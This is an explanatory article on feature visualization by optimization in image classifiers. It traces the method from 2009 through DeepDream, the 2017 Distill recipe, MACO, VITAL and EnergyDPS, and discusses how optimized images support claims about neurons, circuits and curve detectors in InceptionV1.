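# Feature visualization by optimization: finding out what neurons in image networks detect

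## What feature visualization is and where it came from

Feature visualization is a method for finding out what the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to. For an image network, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time until one chosen part of the network responds strongly. A researcher then reads the finished picture as a sign of what that part detects. The idea dates from 2009, and the standard account is *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one category from a fixed list.

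Feature visualization is needed because people who build image classifiers don't specify the steps between photograph and category. They supply photographs and the correct category for each, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers are mostly right. The finished network has thousands of internal units, with no labels to show what each one responds to.

### The units of an image network

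Much of the research on this question has used one network, InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer is one stage of the calculation, which takes in numbers from the previous stage and passes new ones on.

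InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so its layers consist mainly of filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is one neuron's activation. A high activation means that the image at that position contains something close to the pattern in the weights.

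All the neurons that apply the same filter make up a channel. In InceptionV1, the layer mixed4a, somewhat before the middle of the network, has 512 channels, each covering a 14 by 14 grid of positions. That comes to 196 neurons per channel and about 100,000 in the layer. The neurons in a channel all respond to the same pattern in different places, so researchers seldom study them one by one, and many papers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel. The network's nine main blocks, from mixed3a to mixed5b, output 5,488 channels in total, so there is a lot to explain even when counting by channel.

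A researcher can also study a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Here, "unit" means a neuron, a channel or a direction. A unit's feature is the property of the image that it responds to.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

The training procedure takes an image with a known category, measures how wrong the network's answer is, and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. This list of numbers is the gradient. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, leaving the image unchanged, and repeats the process with more images.

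Feature visualization exchanges the two. The weights stay at the values that training gave them, and the program calculates for every pixel how much a small increase would change the activation *a* of the chosen unit. It then moves the whole image *x* by a small step η in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The program repeats this step until the activation barely rises, or for a set number of rounds. InceptionV1 takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each gradient has 150,528 entries. The result is an optimized image. Making it requires no photographs, only a network whose gradient a computer can calculate, and nearly every neural network qualifies.

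On its own, this procedure tends to produce an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a human viewer. Much of the technical work on the method has therefore gone into finding good regularization, which means penalties, constraints or random changes that keep the noise out.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues first stated the idea in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They began with a simpler method, which is to run a collection of images through the network and keep those that activate a given unit most. These images are now called dataset examples. They objected that one has to decide how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common. Often only part of each image causes the high activation, and it is hard to tell by looking which part.

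They then noticed that nothing restricts the search to images that already exist. With the network's weights θ held fixed, they looked for

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where *h* is the unit's activation. In words: among all possible images of a given overall strength ρ, find the one that activates the unit most. Without the limit on strength, a program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For a unit in the first layer, whose input is a weighted sum of the pixels, the answer is a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. Deeper units allow no such shortcut, and there the program has to climb the gradient. Erhan and colleagues called this "activation maximization", a name that is still in use.

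Erhan and colleagues used networks that were tiny by later standards, with three hidden layers trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. The results were better than they had expected. For a given unit, the procedure mostly produced roughly the same pattern from nine different random starting images. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced digit-like shapes, and some units in the natural-image networks produced corners. When the researchers fed each pattern back into the network, the unit it was made for usually responded more strongly than any other. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starting images no longer led to the same pattern. The researchers doubted that any simple picture could represent a unit high up in a network for large images, though they were hopeful about convolutional networks.

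Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried it on such a network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose as their units the outputs of the last layer, one per class, and maximized

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where *S(I)* is the score of the class for the image *I*, and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They used the raw score and not the probability that the network computes from it, because a program can also raise the probability of one class by pushing down the scores of the others. The images that came out are recognizable, if strange, with several aspects of an object's appearance mixed in one frame.

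The same paper contains a second technique, which calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels of one photograph and displays the sizes of the entries as a map. The map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and these tend to lie on the object. This is an early form of attribution, which identifies the parts of a given image that mattered for the network's response. Feature visualization uses the same derivative, but follows it for many steps, changing the image to show what a unit detects independently of any particular photograph. Olah and colleagues warn that some of the literature uses "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

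### DeepDream and the return to single channels

In June 2015 three Google employees made the method famous. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) showed images of classes, such as a banana, produced from noise. It reported that this worked poorly until neighbouring pixels were required to be correlated, as they are in natural images. The optimized images for "dumbbell" all had a muscular arm attached, and the three suggested that the network may never have been given a picture of a dumbbell without one. The method can therefore reveal mistakes in what a network has learned that would be hard to find from a list of its correct and incorrect answers.

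The technique that caught the public's attention starts from an ordinary photograph. The user picks a layer without specifying a unit, and the program amplifies whatever that layer already responds to in the picture. If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the program makes it more birdlike, which makes the layer respond more strongly, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers add strokes and ornaments, while later ones add whole objects, often animals, because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals. The code appeared two weeks later with Mordvintsev and colleagues' post *DeepDream* (2015).

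DeepDream's feedback comes from the quantity it maximizes, which Olah and colleagues write as the sum of the squared activations of all the neurons in a layer. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a neuron's effect on the image is scaled by its activation, and a neuron at zero has no effect. This makes DeepDream good for getting an impression of a layer's level of abstraction but poor for finding out what any one channel does.

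Mordvintsev's notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2016) visualized channels one at a time. Plain gradient steps on a channel in the layer mixed4d gave an image made up mostly of fine detail. To fix this, Mordvintsev split the gradient into bands from coarse to fine, scaled them to equal strength and added them back together, so that broad shapes could grow as quickly as small ones. Ten steps at each of three image sizes then gave a smooth picture in a few seconds on a graphics processor. The 2017 article grew out of this technique. According to its contributions note, Mordvintsev had found that normalizing the gradient's frequencies changed the results radically, and Olah recast the finding as ordinary optimization with a different description of the image.

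### Edges, textures, patterns, parts, objects

With the improved method, Olah and colleagues made an optimized image for every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b and put them all online. The announcement, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), claimed that the images show what every neuron of a strong vision model detects. It also claimed that together they show the network building up abstractions step by step, with edges combining into textures, textures into patterns, and patterns into parts of objects and then objects.

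The table follows this progression through the network. Its entries for the first five layers come from *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, a later catalogue by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), and the rest come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

| Layer | Channels | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at particular angles, contrasts between colours |
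| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position or of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the channels), tiny curves, corners, first textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries of objects, spirals, fur, very small heads |
| mixed4a | 512 | Dog eyes, bookshelves, text and rivets |
| mixed4b | 512 | Billiard balls, buildings, trees in front of sky and ground |
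| mixed4c | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 528 | Dog snouts, snake heads, primates |
| mixed4e | 832 | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | 832 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 1,024 | Mostly collages without a clear subject |

The progression is real but less tidy than the slogan. Texture channels still appear as late as mixed4e, where they respond to surfaces such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. From mixed4d on, more and more channels are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The channel for turtle shells also responds to fretted instruments, and another responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, though these look alike. The results are hardest to interpret in mixed5b, the last block before the classification, where the neurons no longer seemed to the researchers to stand for particularly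 meaningful ideas.

The evidence is also uneven from row to row. For the first five layers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues combined optimized images with dataset examples and the weights that connect each channel to its neighbours, although they spent only a few minutes on many channels. The entries for later layers are captions to selected examples, based on the researchers' interpretations of the images.

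Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization on its own "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they saw it as one tool to combine with others. An optimized image usually shows one extreme case of what activates a unit, whereas dataset examples can also show what activates it weakly or moderately. Olah and colleagues also left open which units are the right ones to study and how units work together.

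### Software and present use

The code behind the article became a library called Lucid, which Google Open Source's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced in March 2018. The repository is now archived and was last changed in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. According to its README, Lucid does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the framework it depends on.

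People who want to reproduce the 2017 images today mostly have to use Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework. Its last packaged release was in May 2021, according to piwheels' *torch-lucent* page, though Ecosyste.ms records changes to the code as late as March 2025. Horama, a newer PyTorch library, implements a 2023 variant called MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image and optimizes only how the waves line up. On PyPI's *Horama* page, its developers recommend Lucent for fidelity to the original work and Xplique, the other newer option, for a maintained TensorFlow implementation.

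Researchers still use the method, often on units that the 2017 article did not consider. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of a large set. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the group of neurons that contributed to a particular prediction. The choice between searching a dataset for images and synthesizing them also remains open. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), finding dataset examples takes a lot of computation, because every unit must be run on a large collection, and the collection may lack the informative image. The paper's objection to optimized images is that hand-designed regularization may bias them.

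The furthest extension of feature visualization so far is to a model that predicts brain-scan responses instead of classifying images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used this model to optimize images for seven regions of the visual cortex. The patterns grew larger and more complex from the early region V1 to the later V4, as neuroscientists expect. For the region that responds to faces, the optimized images raised the predicted response to about four times that of a natural photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples of what the region responds to.

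## How to make an image that shows a feature and not noise

A researcher first chooses which number the program should raise. For a feature inside the network, this can be the activation of one neuron or the sum of a channel's activations over all positions. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel sum for most of its images. Each copy of the pattern adds to the sum, so channel images often repeat one motif many times. For an impression of a whole layer, the program can raise the sum of the layer's squared activations, as DeepDream does.

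Newer networks need slightly different calculations. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat the numbers at one position in the list, combined across all patches, as a channel. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* weights the highest activation anywhere in the image by 0.3 and the average activation by 0.7 to suppress repeated textures.

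For a class, the program can raise either the class's score *s* or the probability that the network computes from all the scores with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score because the program can raise a class's probability without adding evidence for that class to the image. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 4 and 4, which gives the first a probability of 58%. If the program pushes the other two scores down to 0, the first class's probability rises to 99%, although its score is still 5.

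Optimizing scores usually gives better images than optimizing probabilities, but Olah and colleagues were not sure why. Probabilities may be harder to optimize. A reformulation that sometimes makes this easier did not help in their experience, though they report that probabilities work well when combined with a strong model of what real images look like.

### Where the noise comes from

Whatever the objective *f*, most methods look for

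x* = arg max f(x) − λR(x)

where *R* is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. Each gradient step now follows f(x) − λR(x) instead of the activation alone. With λ at zero, this is plain gradient ascent, and tuning the step size does not keep the noise out. In a long run, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can find such changes by following the gradient with respect to the pixels, as feature visualization does.

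An image can be treated as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and shading, while edges, fine texture and noise need high ones. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but the gradient often has large high-frequency components, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out.

Part of the noise comes from how the networks are built. Many convolutional layers use a stride, so they skip positions when they apply a filter. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its placements overlap on every second pixel. The gradient for a pixel adds up the effects of all the placements that cover it, so it tends to alternate between larger and smaller values from one pixel to the next. In two dimensions, this makes a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations into one, also leave checkerboards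 in the gradient. Olah and colleagues thought these checkerboards were an important part of the explanation, but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

### Remedies and their costs

The mildest remedies penalize high frequencies. *R* can be the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, or the program can blur the image slightly after each step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. But real edges also consist of high frequencies, so they fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this fading a little.

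Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the program maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image. A pattern that produces a high activation only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then loses its advantage. Even small random changes help a lot, though *SALVE* still combines them with penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

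Random changes also lower the activation the program reaches. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this on class scores in a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. When they switched off the random changes in the 2017 method, the score rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images became less like photographs.

The strongest remedies use a learned prior, a second model that has learned what real images look like. One version searches only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, optimizes a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the picture activates the chosen neurons. This limits the search to pictures that a prompt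 can produce. When *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tried DEXTER on a sparse autoencoder feature, the best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods.

### Fourier parameterization

The main technical contribution of the 2017 article was to store the image as the strengths of the waves that make it up, instead of as pixels, and to scale those strengths so that low frequencies can grow quickly.

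A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a unit's activation is

a = c₁ + 3c₈

where *c₁* and *c₈* are the strengths of a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 8. A plain gradient step adds the two waves in the ratio 1 to 3, so the fine wave grows faster. Now let the program optimize *z₁* and *z₈* instead, with each wave's strength equal to *z* divided by the frequency: c₁ = z₁ and c₈ = z₈/8. The activation becomes z₁ + (3/8)z₈, so a step changes *z₁* and *z₈* in the ratio 1 to 3/8. Turning *z₈* back into a wave divides it by 8 again, and the image gains the two waves in the ratio 1 to 3/64. The coarse wave now grows about 21 times as fast as the fine one.

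The new description of the image does not change the unit, so every image still produces the same activation and the maxima stay where they were. If the image's overall strength is limited, the best mixture is still 1 to 3. A penalty on high frequencies would move that maximum, whereas the new description changes only the path towards it. A deep network has many local maxima, and the path determines which one the program reaches. In optimization, changing the description this way is called preconditioning.

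Colours need similar treatment, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and had the program optimize uncorrelated combinations of the three colours.

"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether optimizing in Fourier space only speeds up the search or also regularizes it. The images kept improving as the number of steps was multiplied, which suggests that the search is slow and has not settled, so the Fourier method may only be speeding it up. But with all other regularization switched off, the Fourier method still seemed to produce fewer high-frequency patterns.

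### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combines the Fourier description with random changes to the image. Unless the article notes otherwise, its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program:

1. pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels
3. scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
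4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
6. crops off the padding.

Adam adjusts the step for each number according to the recent size of its gradient. In the example above, its first step would change *z₁* and *z₈* by the same amount, which would add the coarse and fine waves to the image in the ratio 1 to 1/8. This still favours the coarse wave, but less than the ratio 1 to 3/64 does.

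Fourier-based optimization is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoder features in a convolutional network.

### Newer networks and MACO

The recipe works less well on networks that came after InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in the high frequencies than the ImageNet photographs did. They did not see this in the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suggest that favoring low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep networks, and they report that adding more random transformations does not help.

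A simple Fourier method may not fail in every case, however. Zhu and Cangelosi ran one for 1,000 steps on four networks, including ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, and reported recognizable features of ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples in all four. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse. The results cover only a few distinctive classes, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

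Fel and colleagues' alternative, MACO, imposes the frequencies of natural images as a fixed condition. A wave has a magnitude *r*, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))]

*F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, τ is a random change and *E* is the average over such changes. High-frequency noise cannot build up, because no wave can grow. The choice to change only the phase is based on earlier experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO takes 256 steps and needs only two random changes, a little added noise and a crop that keeps, on average, a quarter of the image.

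To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made images of classes in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, they assigned 82 to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64% of the 2017 method's. For images of classes in a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84% and 25 to 62%. The researchers acknowledge that if a network relies on something with unnatural frequencies, MACO's images may be unable to show it because their frequencies are natural.

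### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations throughout the network are distributed like those of real images, instead of maximizing the activation. The method starts with 50 reference images: random training photographs of the class being visualized or, for an inner neuron, the patches of photographs that activate it most.

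For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions in each reference image from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists. It matches the optimized image's activations to this averaged list by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0 and 1 at three positions, and the reference list is 0, 1, 2. The highest activation gets the highest target, so the targets are 2, 0 and 1. The program reduces the squared differences between activations and targets, here by lowering the 5 toward 2. This discourages extreme activations and repetition, since a motif that fills the image produces more high activations than the reference photographs do.

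For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron under study. Otherwise, the image for a neuron that detects an animal's ear could show grass just because the reference photographs contain grass.

The table gives the percentage of class images that each of two models assigned to the intended class. One is the network the image was made for, and the other is CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

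| Network | Own network: Fourier | Own network: MACO | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1 | 66.1 | 99.97 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
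| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

ResNet50 recognizes only 21% of images made to raise its own class scores. Raising one score before softmax does not stop other scores from rising even more. For example, ResNet50 classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place.

Görgün and colleagues ran their Fourier baseline with MACO's settings, so its 21% is not a score for the full 2017 recipe. MACO's 29% is hard to reconcile with the 82 to 97% that Fel and colleagues report from other classifiers. The two groups used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes. Increasing the size from 224 to 1,024 pixels alone cut MACO's score on ResNet50 to 2%.

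VITAL's 67% from CLIP is better evidence than its 99.9%, because a network will almost inevitably assign an image to a class if the image reproduces the network's activations for that class. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of real activations, reached 100% on ResNet50, but CLIP classified only 30% of its images correctly.

VITAL's lead is smaller on inner neurons. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. VITAL images produced a higher activation than the photograph in about 56% of pairings. Fourier and MACO images, which are designed to maximize activation, did so in only 31% and 26%.

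VITAL's use of reference images brings back some of the dependence on data that optimization was meant to avoid. Olah and colleagues valued optimization because it can separate what activates a unit from what only appears alongside it in photographs. If an arm holds the dumbbell in most reference photographs, the references push VITAL toward drawing an arm, whether or not the network relies on one. Weighting by contribution counteracts this, but the standard version for classes leaves it out. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition rate for the generated images fell from 67% to 47%. The rate for ResNet50, the network being visualized, stayed at 99.9%, so a network's recognition of its own images is a poor check on whether the references were right.

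### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximizing

The newest of these methods, EnergyDPS, comes from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, which objects to searching for a maximum at all. The image that maximizes f(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). With many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For instance, if every pixel came independently from a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, but almost every image drawn at random would be noise.

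EnergyDPS therefore draws samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where *p* is the distribution of images that a diffusion model has learned, *s* is the unit's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Of two images that are equally probable under *p*, one with an activation higher by 1 becomes exp(β) times as likely. Among all distributions with the same average activation, *q* departs least from *p*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

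A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, calculates which change would raise the unit's activation on that prediction, and shifts the current image accordingly. This only approximates *q*, because the exact correction for a half-finished image is unknown.

The main test used 100 sparse autoencoder features from DINOv3, a large vision model, with each method tuned to reach a similar activation. On QualiCLIP, an automatic image-quality score, EnergyDPS averaged 0.58 and MACO 0.42. On a second quality score, NRQM, they averaged 6.8 and 4.5. Neither score measures whether an image shows the right feature. The paper describes its version of MACO as optimizing pixels directly, which Fel and colleagues' method does not do, so the comparison may be unfair to MACO.

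Making an image took 96 seconds with EnergyDPS and 48 with MACO. Searching ImageNet for dataset examples took 4,252 seconds per feature, although one pass through the photographs could in principle find examples for many features at once.

Like other learned priors, the diffusion model affects the result. Replacing it with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces lowered the average QualiCLIP score from 0.58 to 0.48.

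## How to get from the image to a claim about a neuron

Suppose that the photographs that activate a unit most all show boats on water. The unit might detect boats, or it might detect water. Optimization can help to tell the two apart, according to *Feature Visualization*. The argument has three premises:

1. The starting image is random noise, so it contains neither boats nor water.
2. The program makes each change because the gradient predicts that it will raise the unit's activation.
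3. Nothing else affects what appears in the image.

If all three hold and the finished image shows hulls without water, then hulls activate the unit and the water was probably incidental. In *Zoom In*, an essay proposing to explain InceptionV1 one neuron at a time, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) accept this reasoning. They write that optimized images of curves establish "a causal link" between curves and activation.

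The causal argument is weakest in assuming that only the unit affects the image, because regularization affects it too. Regularization can remove edges that the unit responds to or, with a learned prior, add things that the unit ignores, such as water. Weaker regularization makes the assumption more accurate, but the resulting images look less like those the network processes in use. Researchers have since tested the argument in experiments.

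Even if all three premises hold, the image shows only one way to activate the unit strongly, and it may contain details that nobody can explain. For example, optimized images for curve detectors have short lines sticking out at right angles to the curve. The lines appear in many networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The researchers who studied them suggested, without favouring either explanation, that the lines come from wheel spokes and clock markings or are a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

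### Several images instead of one

A single optimized image can mislead, as it does for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a. The image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. To check this, *Feature Visualization* optimized several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from each other.

For each image, the program takes every pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer, multiplies their activations at each position, and adds up the products:

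Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of *i*) × (activation of *j*), summed over all positions

The resulting table *G*, called a Gram matrix, records which channels are active together but not where. The program compares the tables for each pair of images by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for tables with nothing in common to 1 for tables that differ only in scale. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of these similarities, and the program maximizes it along with the unit's activation.

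Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image A, both channels have an activation of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while in image B both are active only on the right. The tables for A and B are identical, so moving a pattern sideways earns no reward. In image C, one channel is active only on the left and the other only on the right. The channels are never active together, so the similarity between C and A is only 0.71.

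With the diversity term, some of the images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges. The unit therefore seems to respond mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this. They included a spoon, which should not activate a dog-head detector but was close to dog fur in colour and texture.

The diversity term also weakens the causal argument, because the program then changes the images to make them differ as well as to activate the neuron. This can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. The term may also divide a feature in unnatural ways. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

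For unit 55 in mixed4e, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. The optimized images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle feature common to them. Olah and colleagues therefore reject, in *Zoom In*, the explanation that the unit detects a shape cats and cars share. Unit 55 is polysemantic, so no single name will fit it.

### How names make the weights readable

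Explaining a network also requires an account of how its units work together. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares a trained network to computer code with the meaning of every variable missing, including those for "wheel", "window" and "car". The weights between units correspond to the code's operations, which make sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. The circuits researchers therefore used optimized images and dataset examples to give units provisional names, then interpreted the weights between those units.

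One unit in mixed4c detects cars. It takes input from three units in the previous block, mixed4b, which detect windows, wheels and car bodies. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position it covers, so the weights also show that the car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose the weights from the wheel detector are 2 at the bottom of the filter and −1 at the top, and the weights from the window detector are 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom. If both detectors have an activation of 1, a window above a wheel contributes 2 + 2 = 4 to the car detector. An upside-down car contributes −1 − 1 = −2, which the network replaces with zero. We can interpret these four weights because we know what the two input neurons detect.

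Researchers can also use the weights to check the names they give neurons. The wheel detector's positive weights lie at the bottom of the car detector's filter, where a car's wheels would be. There would be no obvious reason for this if the researchers had misread the wheel detector's image. They can also edit a weight and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted from their explanation.

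A longer circuit recognizes dog heads. Over three layers, the network has separate units for heads facing left and right, and each group reduces the other's activation. Later units respond to both directions. The optimized image for a unit that detects dog heads from any angle has an impossible geometry, so it does not show what a typical input looks like, but dataset examples confirmed that the unit responds to dogs.

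The car circuit becomes harder to follow after mixed4c, because the next block has no dedicated car detector and spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. But superposition makes the weights much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

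### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

Some researchers doubted that neurons detect anything people can describe. Olah and colleagues therefore chose a modest test case, a family of ten units in mixed3b that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. They list seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves.

| Evidence | Finding | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | They reliably show curves | Curves cause the activation |
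| Dataset examples | Clear curves activate a unit strongly, and imperfect or rotated ones moderately | How the unit behaves on real photographs |
| Drawn curves | The response depends on the angle, and straight lines and sharp corners produce no strong response | The effect of changing one property at a time |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, that of the next unit rises | The units detect the same shape at different angles |
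| Incoming weights | They combine smaller curves and lines into a larger curve | A mechanism, with no sign of a second one |
| Outgoing weights | Later detectors of circles and spirals use the units | The rest of the network treats them as curve detectors |
| Weights set by hand | A rebuilt version behaves much like the original | The explanation is detailed enough to reproduce the units |

The incoming weights are the easiest to picture. The positive weights from a detector of small curves to a detector of large curves at the same angle form a curve. At each point along it, a small curve running in the right direction raises the larger detector's activation. Small curves that bend the opposite way lower it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the full procedure from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

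Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Curve Detectors* that optimized images were not enough because a unit could behave quite differently at ordinary activations than at extreme ones. The unit they studied most closely, 379, is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Its optimized images were always curves, even with a diversity term, which is good evidence against a second, equally strong cause of activation but does not exclude a weaker one.

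Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at the wrong angle, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The categories matched different ranges of activation well, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. A closer look gave this some support, revealing faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated.

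That closer look used feature visualization in a second way. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so someone relying on dataset examples might call it a clock detector. For a single photograph, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379 to get that neuron's contribution. They then optimized an image for all these contributions together. The resulting image showed which curves in the photograph had activated the unit.

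Dataset examples can also correct a neuron's name. Photographs from the dataset showed that unit 406 in mixed4a detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Before that, it looked like a detector of upward-facing curves that oddly also responded at two other angles.

The researchers spent months studying the curve detectors, though they had expected to spend a week. They still consider an optimized image together with dataset examples strong evidence of what a unit does, and report that they understood the basics of these units at first glance. But curves are simple shapes in an early layer, and judging unit 143 at first glance would have led to the wrong conclusion.

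### From neurons to directions

Polysemantic neurons suggest that a single neuron is often the wrong thing to visualize. *Feature Visualization* had already tried combinations of neurons. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions in activation space also often gave interpretable images, though less often than single neurons did. But there are endless directions to choose from, and the researchers had almost no idea how to find the meaningful ones.

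Sparse autoencoders offer a way to choose. They approximate a layer's activations *x* with a few active features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each *dᵢ* is a direction, *fᵢ(x)* is the activation of that feature, and *b* is a constant. Because *fᵢ* has a gradient, a program can optimize an image for a feature just as it does for a neuron.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied an autoencoder to the network's first five layers. The known curve detectors leave gaps at some angles, and the autoencoder found features that fill several of them. Gorton confirmed this with drawn curves like those in the earlier research, so the result does not depend on interpreting optimized images.

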